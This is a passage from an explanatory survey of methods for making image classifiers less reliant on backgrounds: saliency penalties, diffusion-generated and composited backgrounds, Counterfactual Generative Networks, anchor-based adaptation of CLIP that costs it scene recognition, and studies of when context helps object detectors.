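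The penalty helps only if it uses the right mask. Nagano and colleagues tested this on locating birds in photographs, using training images made by pasting a rectangle from one picture into another. The score was 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with the right mask, but it fell to about 61% when they penalised random pixels or all pixels.

Moderate mask errors did little harm, unlike with AutoBackSwap. Enlarging or shrinking the object's area by 30% changed accuracy on Waterbirds by at most 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. A mask that is too small makes the network somewhat less sensitive to the bird's edges, but the whole bird stays in place in the picture, and no piece of it appears behind another bird.

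The penalty cannot replace new backgrounds, because it measures only the effect of small changes. A network might label any scene with enough blue "water" and every other scene "land". Slightly altering a pixel in a very blue scene would not change the network's output, so the penalty would be close to zero. Replacing the lake with a forest would still change the label. Chang and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on the original Waterbirds images, without new backgrounds, which raised accuracy on unusual pairings by only 1.5 points. A stronger version made the saliency maps fit the birds better but lowered that accuracy to 72.4%, below that of ordinary training.

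## Generating objects and backgrounds with separate image models

AutoBackSwap can use only backgrounds that appear in the training photographs. An image generator, a program that turns a written description into a picture, can supply any number of new scenes and objects. However, pictures generated from a description such as "a camel on a beach" and labeled "camel" can still carry the correlation between camels and deserts, because generators learn from captioned photographs, and most photographs of camels presumably show them in deserts.

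### Scenery that comes with the object

Most current generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, report that "a duck" almost always comes with water and that "a polar bear" appears in snow. A request for a butterfly in a bee's hive often produces a butterfly on a flower. The early steps fix the layout, which later steps cannot revise. Given a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the model produced a night scene with a moon in the first steps. The scene stayed in daylight when Huberman and colleagues began with "dog" and "bird" and switched to "wolf" and "bat" later.

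Telling an image generator what to leave out is unreliable. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023) found in *ASPIRE* that Stable Diffusion usually added dogs to a picture of a dog sled, and often did so even when the prompt said "without a dog".

Classifiers trained on generated images also learn the correlation between objects and backgrounds. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) measured the background gap on ImageNet-9 for networks trained only on real images and for networks trained only on generated ones.

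| Network | Training images | Same-class backgrounds (%) | Random-class backgrounds (%) | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 87.0 | 81.4 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 44.4 | 35.8 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B | Real | 87.5 | 79.6 | 7.9 |
| ViT-B | Generated | 77.0 | 71.6 | 5.4 |

The networks in the second and fourth rows learned from no real photographs, so their reliance on backgrounds must have come from the generated images. The prompts for the ResNet-50 named one of 365 kinds of place along with the object, while those for the ViT-B gave only the class name. Naming a place evidently did not eliminate that reliance, and the two networks differ in too many other ways to tell whether it helped.

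*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a generator more directly by using it as a classifier. The procedure adds noise to a picture and chooses the label whose prompt best helps the diffusion model reconstruct it. The diffusion model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.3% when the background was missing, whereas a CLIP model still scored 97.1%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which adds up the error over all pixels and so gives a large background more weight than a small object.

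### One network for each part of the picture

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) train separate networks to generate an object's shape, its texture and the background. They then composite the outputs in the usual way, using the shape as the mask.

All three networks start as copies of BigGAN, an older generator that produces an image of an ImageNet object and its background from a class label and random numbers. Each network then learns to produce only its own part of the image.

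1. The shape network draws an object, and a ready-made detector of conspicuous objects turns the drawing into a mask. Penalties push every pixel of the mask towards 0 or 1 and keep the mask from covering almost none or almost all of the picture.
2. The texture network fills the whole frame with the object's surface. Its output has to resemble a grid of 36 small patches cut from the object, which removes the outline.
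3. The background network learns to draw pictures in which the same detector finds nothing conspicuous. The object gradually shrinks and disappears, and scenery takes its place.

During training, the three networks receive the same label and random numbers as an unmodified BigGAN, and their combined picture has to match BigGAN's. After training, the program draws labels for the shape, texture and background independently, with all classes equally likely, so the background's class gives no information about the shape's class. An image might combine the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry and an underwater scene. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations.

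The networks need training penalties to keep object and background separate. Sauer and Geiger removed one penalty at a time and measured the pictures with the Inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images. The full method scored 130.2, compared with 202.9 for BigGAN. Its score rose to 198.4 without the texture penalty and to 195.6 without the background penalty, because a single network was then drawing nearly the whole picture. Choosing a model by its Inception score would therefore have favoured versions that failed to separate object from background.

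The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* criticises the method as computationally demanding because it relies on BigGAN. Sauer and Geiger trained their model in only 12 hours on one graphics card, but they started from a BigGAN that others had trained on 512 processor cores.

### Coloured digits and ImageNet-9

Sauer and Geiger first tested the method on handwritten digits. In one training set, each digit had its own colour. In a second, each digit also had its own background colour, and in a third, striped and veined textures replaced the colours. The test images showed digits with random colours and textures. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10%.

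| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Original and independently drawn parts | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

In the middle row, which serves as a control, an ordinary generator reproduced the correlation between digit and colour, and its images hardly helped. The improvement in the last row therefore came from drawing the labels independently, which did not require any training images that broke the correlation.

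For ImageNet, which is harder, Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and composite images, with three outputs that predict the classes of the shape, texture and background. They average the three outputs to classify a real photograph. This reduced the background gap on ImageNet-9 to 3.3 points, from 7.3 with training on ImageNet alone. Accuracy with random-class backgrounds rose from 78.9% to 80.1%, while accuracy with same-class backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. Thus 2.8 points of the 4-point reduction came from the network getting less help from same-class backgrounds, and only 1.2 from its coping better with random-class ones.

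Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 95.6% to 94.2% on the original ImageNet-9 photographs and from 76.1% to 74.0% on ImageNet. Nauen and colleagues also paired objects with random backgrounds but raised ImageNet accuracy for many networks, so choosing backgrounds independently of objects is probably not the main cause of the drop. Their objects came from photographs, while Sauer and Geiger's objects had generated outlines and often the texture of something else.

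Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to the difference between generated and real images. The classifier's design may also contribute. One of its three outputs is trained to recognise the background's class, so averaging the outputs lets the background influence the answer again.

### Keeping the real object and repainting the rest

Newer generators can fill in a chosen region of a photograph, so the object no longer has to be generated. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, CVPR workshop, 2026) uses this approach on Waterbirds.

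1. A detector finds the bird from its name, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model for infilling, repaints everything outside the outline. It does so four times for each bird, with prompts for an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
3. The program pastes the original bird back, using a slightly shrunken mask with a blurred edge.
4. The detector checks the result, and the program discards any image in which it no longer finds the bird.

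Every bird gets the same two water prompts and two land prompts, so the kind of background does not predict the label in the repainted images. Yadav and colleagues then train a network to give two versions of the same bird similar internal representations. Finally, they train it to classify the birds, weighting all groups equally for the first two passes and then using Group DRO.

On Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues' method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy and 95.4% average accuracy, against 70.8% and 91.6% for ordinary training. But DFR, which retrains only the last layer and needs no generated images, is listed at 92.3% worst-group accuracy in the same comparison, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. AutoBackSwap reached 93.0% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests without the background labels that Yadav and colleagues' method needs. On Waterbirds, at least, backgrounds generated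 by a diffusion model have no clear advantage over backgrounds taken from the training set.

Without the step that matches versions of the same bird, training on the generated images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% listed for Group DRO without any generated images.

### Mixing real and generated images

One possible reason is that the training set also contained the original photographs. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding generated images to a biased training set always leaves some link between the label and the combination of background and image source. Among the real images, a land background still predicts the label "landbird", so a network that can tell real images from generated ones can keep using the background to classify the real ones.

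The effect can be large even when the combined set looks balanced. Suppose each Waterbirds photograph is combined with four repainted versions of it, and training draws equally from the four groups of bird and background. Land then appears behind both kinds of bird equally often. But about 93% of the images with original land backgrounds show landbirds, compared with only 41% of those with repainted land backgrounds. A network that had learned to distinguish original from repainted backgrounds would still make background-based mistakes on the test images, which all have original backgrounds.

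Qraitem and colleagues propose training first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. They tested this on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dog and bird images in which at least 95% of each class has its usual background. They generated the balanced set with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named both the animal and the background.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
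| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Generated images only | 51.2 |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 48.9 |
| Real images plus generated images for the rarer groups | 59.5 |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6 |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6 |

The network can relearn the old correlation in the second stage because the real images are still biased. The balance of the generated images in the first stage also affected accuracy. In a smile-recognition task on face images, where gender was the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after pretraining on balanced images and 69.6% after pretraining on generated images with the original bias.

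### Conditions for separate generation

The prompt for the object must not bring in scenery. One way to avoid this is to ask for a plain background. *One2multi Learning* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking for a scene, using ten generated pictures with a background and ten without for each category. A pretrained network extracted features from the pictures, and their average served as the category's reference. The researchers then labelled real photographs by their similarity to these references and scored the results by the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of labels.

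With one picture per category, plain backgrounds raised the score on the photograph collection VOC by 5 to 8 points for all four networks pretrained with a method called DINO. With ten pictures, the gain shrank to 2 to 4 points. On Microsoft COCO, plain backgrounds also did better with one picture, but three of the four networks did better with scenes when given ten. Averaging ten pictures probably cancels scenery that varies between them, while scenery they share stays in the averaged reference and can help on ordinary photographs. Neither collection tests misleading backgrounds, where shared scenery would do harm.

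An object generated on a plain background may still come with items associated with it. *ContextBias* (2026) examined 66,240 generated pictures of people in various roles and found that clothing and tools associated with a role often appeared even in unrelated settings. Similarly, a camel generated on a beach might still have a saddle, which the mask would then include.

The mask must also exclude the original background. In Sauer and Geiger's method, the texture of a small bird high in the sky can include large areas of sky, which then appear with the bird on every new background. Yadav and colleagues shrink the mask before pasting the bird back, which removes the fringe of the old scene but may cut off the tip of a beak. Their final check would not catch either fault, because a detector can still find a bird with some water around its feet.

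The generator must also not change the object to suit the scene. *CSF* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt did not specify the kind of fruit and only the setting changed, with 40 pictures for each setting. The mix of fruits differed substantially between settings. If a prompt asks only for "a waterbird", the generator may likewise choose different species for a lake and a forest, and the background would then predict the species. Pasting back the original pixels prevents this, as does generating the object before choosing its background, though with the second method the pasted object will not match the light in the scene.

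Some methods keep the background and repaint the object. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) keep the region that misled a classifier and have Stable Diffusion redraw the rest to fit the correct label. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 77.9%. The method supplies the missing combinations of object and background, but the classifier then learns what a waterbird looks like partly from generated birds.

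Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers on pictures from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though those generators followed prompts more closely. The newer generators' pictures were less varied and had less realistic textures. This is a reason to use real objects where they are available and generate only the backgrounds.

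Finally, the program must choose backgrounds without regard to the label. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this for whole generated pictures in *Beyond Objects*. A captioning model describes the background and pose in each training photograph, calling the object "an aircraft" or "a bird" so that the description does not reveal its class. They fine-tune a generator on these descriptions, then combine each class name with descriptions drawn from the entire dataset. With five real photographs per aircraft type, a classifier reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method using generated images. The test photographs were ordinary, so the gain may come as much from more varied images as from breaking the correlation between class and background.

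Yadav and colleagues seem to depart from this rule on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats on sofas and beds and dogs near benches and bicycles. They describe repainting the images with surroundings typical of the other class, putting cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In the repainted images, an outdoor scene would then predict "cat", the reverse of the original correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, 3.4 points above the best competing method. However, every test image shows a cat or dog on a shelf, so this accuracy does not show whether the network learned the reversed correlation.

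## An image-text model trained to ignore backgrounds, and what it lost

The cases so far used composites to train a network on one set of labels. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used composites to adapt two general-purpose image-text models, CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, so that any classifier later built on them would depend less on backgrounds.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. Programmers can use CLIP to classify pictures by matching them to class names or by training a small classifier on the image embeddings alone.

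### Objects and scenes as sums

The method starts from an observation about composites: the embedding of a bird on a beach is roughly the embedding of the bird plus the embedding of the beach. Write v(o) for the embedding of the object alone, v(c) for that of the background alone and v(o, c) for that of the composite, all scaled to length 1. Zaazou and Thomas measured

S = cosine of the angle between v(o, c) and v(o) + v(c),

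which is 1 when the composite's embedding points exactly in the direction of the sum. Over 300,000 composites of COCO objects and scenes from Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, S averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP. Four networks trained without captions scored between 0.66 and 0.75.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because S also rises when all embeddings resemble one another. Suppose a network ignored the object completely, so that v(o, c) = v(c). If the cosine between v(o) and v(c) is r, then

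S = √((1 + r)/2),

and r = 0.34 is enough for a score of 0.82. Zaazou and Thomas ran a similar test on pairs of words, for which they also report r. For one CLIP text network r was 0.61, so a network that ignored one of the two words would score 0.90, which is exactly what CLIP scored. Fortunately, the method does not need exact sums. It only needs the effects of individual backgrounds to cancel when averaged.

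### Pairing birds with scenes

The procedure has four steps.

1. Cut about 5,000 birds out of CUB, a collection of bird photographs with exact outlines, leaving out all birds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets.
2. Paste each bird onto ten random scenes, compute the embeddings with the original model and average them. The result, rescaled to length 1, is the bird's *anchor*.
3. Paste each bird onto five random scenes and train the image network to move each composite's embedding towards the bird's anchor.
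4. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its embeddings for whatever task is at hand.

If embeddings are sums, an anchor is roughly v(o) plus the average of ten background embeddings. That average differs from the average over all scenes by an error whose variance shrinks as one over the number of scenes. Since the program draws scenes without regard to the bird, the remaining background says almost nothing about the species. The loss in step 3 is

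1 − cosine of the angle between the composite's embedding and the anchor.

This is close to penalising Jin and Rinard's context bias directly. The network cannot lower the loss by giving every picture the same embedding, because the anchors are fixed in advance and differ from bird to bird.

Zaazou and Thomas tested how much the anchors matter by replacing them with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. But average accuracy was 23.1% on real photographs of bramblings and bulbuls, where most test images had the other species' training background. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score this low means that the classifier was relying on the background. Both species are landbirds, so the training had pushed them towards the same vector, leaving the classifier little except the background to tell them apart.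 Zaazou and Thomas suspect that the network had lost much of its information about birds, but that alone would not push accuracy below the level of guessing.

### Results on Waterbirds

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with and without exceptions to the correlation in the classifier's training set.

| Method | CLIP, with exceptions | CLIP, without | SigLIP 2, with exceptions | SigLIP 2, without |
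|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, linear classifier | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| DFR | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Same composites, ordinary loss | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Anchors | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

Removing the exceptions lowered the adapted models' scores by half a point or less. Zaazou and Thomas believe they are the first to exceed 90% without exceptions, though AutoBackSwap's 92.2% is about the same.

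The third row separates the effect of the composites from that of the loss. For CLIP without exceptions, training on the composites with labels and the ordinary loss raised accuracy by 47 points, and the anchors added another 20. The anchors' lead over the ordinary loss depends heavily on the starting weights, ranging from 4 to 28 points across four published sets of CLIP weights.

With class names alone and no further classifier, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.1%. (Roder and Schweighofer's figure for unadapted CLIP was 31.5%, so this starting point varies too.)

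Waterbirds is as favourable a test for this method as it was for AutoBackSwap. A harder test used real photographs of vehicles, with every car on grass and every truck on water in the classifier's training set. Zaazou and Thomas had adapted CLIP with cut-outs of vehicles other than trucks, yet worst-group accuracy was still 30 points higher than with the original model. The adapted model had apparently become less sensitive to the scenery behind vehicles in general.

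The method needs few objects if each appears on many backgrounds. With only 50 birds on at least 16 scenes each, accuracy stayed within 3% of the full result. Rough masks lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 91.6% with exact masks to 89.9% with masks that were too large and 90.5% with masks that were too small. Masks that are too small do less harm here than in AutoBackSwap because the backgrounds come from other photographs. Rectangular boxes lowered accuracy to 82.5%, probably because the old scenery inside the box is pasted with the bird onto every new scene, so averaging cannot remove it.

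### The loss of scene recognition

Zaazou and Thomas also tested how well the adapted CLIP identified scenes in pictures without birds. Its average accuracy across the 24 kinds of scene they list fell from 89% to 27%. The table shows some of these scenes, with the two kinds of bird for comparison.

| Picture | Original CLIP (%) | Adapted CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76 | 94 |
| Waterbird | 68 | 75 |
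| Classroom | 93 | 0 |
| Ocean | 81 | 1 |
| Canyon | 92 | 1 |
| Rainforest | 79 | 5 |
| Pond | 90 | 41 |
| Sky | 69 | 60 |
| Windmill | 97 | 70 |
| Igloo | 93 | 81 |

The model still recognized windmills and igloos, perhaps because they are objects as much as scenes. The scores for individual categories need some caution, because a model that labeled uncertain images "sky" by default would also score well on skies.

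Scene recognition collapsed because training penalised any difference between the embeddings of the same bird over an ocean and in a classroom. To lower the loss, the network had to make every scene contribute nearly the same thing to the embedding, and a picture without a bird contains only the scene. In principle, the network could have learned to ignore scenery only when a bird was present, but every training picture contained a bird, so nothing rewarded it for telling oceans from classrooms. Training did reduce the differences it penalised, and recognition of birds improved.

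Further training can also easily undo the change. When Zaazou and Thomas then trained the whole network on the biased Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, so they recommend keeping the network frozen. They suggest the method for wildlife cameras and medical images, but advise against it where the surroundings help identify an object. In driving, for example, a red octagon is a stop sign only in a traffic scene. Someone who needs to both ignore and use backgrounds can run the original model alongside the adapted one.

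### A blurred animal

Suppose a blurred animal in a field looks equally like a hare and a rabbit, and hares are nine times as common as rabbits in such fields. A classifier that ignores the field can only guess, so it is right 50% of the time. One that uses the field answers "hare" and is right 90% of the time. In a region where rabbits are nine times as common as hares in such fields, it still answers "hare" and is right only 10% of the time, while the classifier that ignores the field is still right 50% of the time.

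Using the field gains 40 points in the first region and loses 40 in the second. For pictures like this one, it helps overall if the old ratio holds for more than half of the pictures in use.

If the animal's shape in a clear picture favours rabbit by 20 to 1 and the field favours hare by 9 to 1, the combined odds are still 20 to 9 for rabbit. A classifier that weighs the two clues correctly favours the field's clue over the shape's only when the shape's evidence is weaker than 9 to 1. If a tenth of all pictures were as ambiguous as the blurred one and the rest were clear, ignoring the field would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, and using it after the ratio had reversed would lower accuracy by the same amount. A network with a shortcut does worse because it gives the background too much weight even when the object is clear. Xiao and colleagues' estimate that about 35% of ImageNet-9 images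 needed their background came from such a network, so it does not show how many pictures are ambiguous.

### Pasting objects where they belong

People who build object detectors have made the strongest case for keeping context. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, argue that objects of one class tend to occur in similar environments, and that these surroundings become "a crucial source of information" when an object is blurred, badly lit or half hidden. On this view, pasting objects into unrelated scenes, such as boats into living rooms, removes information the detector should learn to use.

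They therefore trained a network to identify where objects belong. Given part of a photograph with a box blanked out, the network predicts which kind of object, if any, the box contained. To make a training image, the program tests 200 random boxes, keeps those where the network scores some kind of object above 0.8, and pastes in up to two matching objects.

*On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), an extended version of this work, repeats the comparison on the larger COCO collection. Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) later found the opposite for objects pasted in random places, in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*. The table gives mean average precision in percent. COCO's score requires more exact bounding boxes, so its figures can't be compared with those for Pascal VOC, a smaller collection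 with 20 kinds of object.

| Experiment | No pasting | Random places | Plausible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvornik and colleagues, Pascal VOC | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.0 |
| Extended version, COCO | 38.6 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues, COCO | 47.2 | 48.2 | – |

The first experiment trained a separate detector for each kind of object on only 1,464 photographs. Pasting objects in random places lowered the score for tables from 61.0 to 45.3 but raised it for birds from 48.8 to 55.1, perhaps because birds appear in so many settings. To check whether visible pasting marks caused the lower scores, Dvornik and colleagues enlarged objects slightly and pasted them back in their original places. The marks alone evidently did little harm, since this raised the average score for five kinds of object from 48.7 to 51.6, whereas replacing every real example with an object pasted at random lowered it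 to 33.9.

Ghiasi and colleagues copied randomly selected objects from one photograph into another without any model of context, so a giraffe might stand beside a footballer. By their count, 46.8% of the pastes moved objects between indoor and outdoor scenes. All seven detectors they compared still scored higher, by 1.3 points on average. On LVIS, a collection with 1,203 kinds of object, random pasting raised their best detector's score for outlining rare kinds by 6.1 points.

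It is unclear why the two groups disagree. Ghiasi and colleagues rescaled their images far more and trained for much longer, but random pasting still helped when they used ordinary rescaling and shorter training. The number of pasted objects may matter, since in one test pasting a single object gained only 0.6 points, while pasting a random selection of objects gained 1.5. Their results contradict the claim that pasting objects in random places does harm, but they did not test whether plausible places would have helped more.

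Neither group tested for background shortcuts. Their test photographs show objects in their usual places, where associating boats with water helps a detector.

### Testing both uses of the background

A fair test of context needs images in which the background misleads as well as images in which it helps. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) creates both by pasting ten kinds of COCO object onto ten plain colours or ten kinds of scene. In most training images, each kind of object has its own usual background. One test puts clear objects on random backgrounds. The other always keeps the usual background but degrades the objects with blur, noise, fog or snow. The table gives accuracy in percent. Fish, the best of the earlier methods, favours changes to the network that help on differently biased parts of the training data at once.

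| Training | Colours, random background | Colours, spoiled object | Scenes, random background | Scenes, spoiled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.1 | 95.2 | 35.4 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 40.9 | 90.6 | 34.2 | 68.2 |
| Fish | 41.1 | 92.7 | 36.9 | 71.3 |
| Ying and colleagues | 43.0 | 92.0 | 36.8 | 73.9 |

Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. Across 170 networks for each kind of background, the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.938 for colours and −0.877 for scenes. The conflict is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because 110 of the 170 networks came from the method that Ying and colleagues propose, run at eleven settings of a parameter that improves one ability while weakening the other. Still, all five earlier methods they tried lowered accuracy on spoiled objects with coloured backgrounds, and four lowered it with scenes.

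Ying and colleagues argue that a network can do well on both tests if it has a *factorised representation*, which stores information about the object and the background in separate directions of the embedding. A classifier can then give the object a large weight and the background a small one, enough to break ties. To test this, they rotated the object directions of ten trained networks into the background directions. Accuracy on random scenes fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, but accuracy on spoiled objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. Separate storage therefore helped the networks ignore a misleading background, but the experiment gives less support to the idea that it helps a network use an informative one.

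Their training method adds two kinds of image to the originals. In the first, the object appears on a random background and the network must name the object. In the second, the object is blacked out and the network must name the background. The total loss is

loss on originals + 0.7 × loss on random backgrounds + 0.3 × loss on backgrounds alone.

The last term rewards the network for telling scenes apart, which Zaazou and Thomas's training did not do. When the backgrounds were scenes, accuracy rose compared with ordinary training, by 1.5 points on the random-background test and 1.9 points on the spoiled-object test. When the backgrounds were plain colours, accuracy rose 13.9 points on random backgrounds but fell 3.2 points on spoiled objects.
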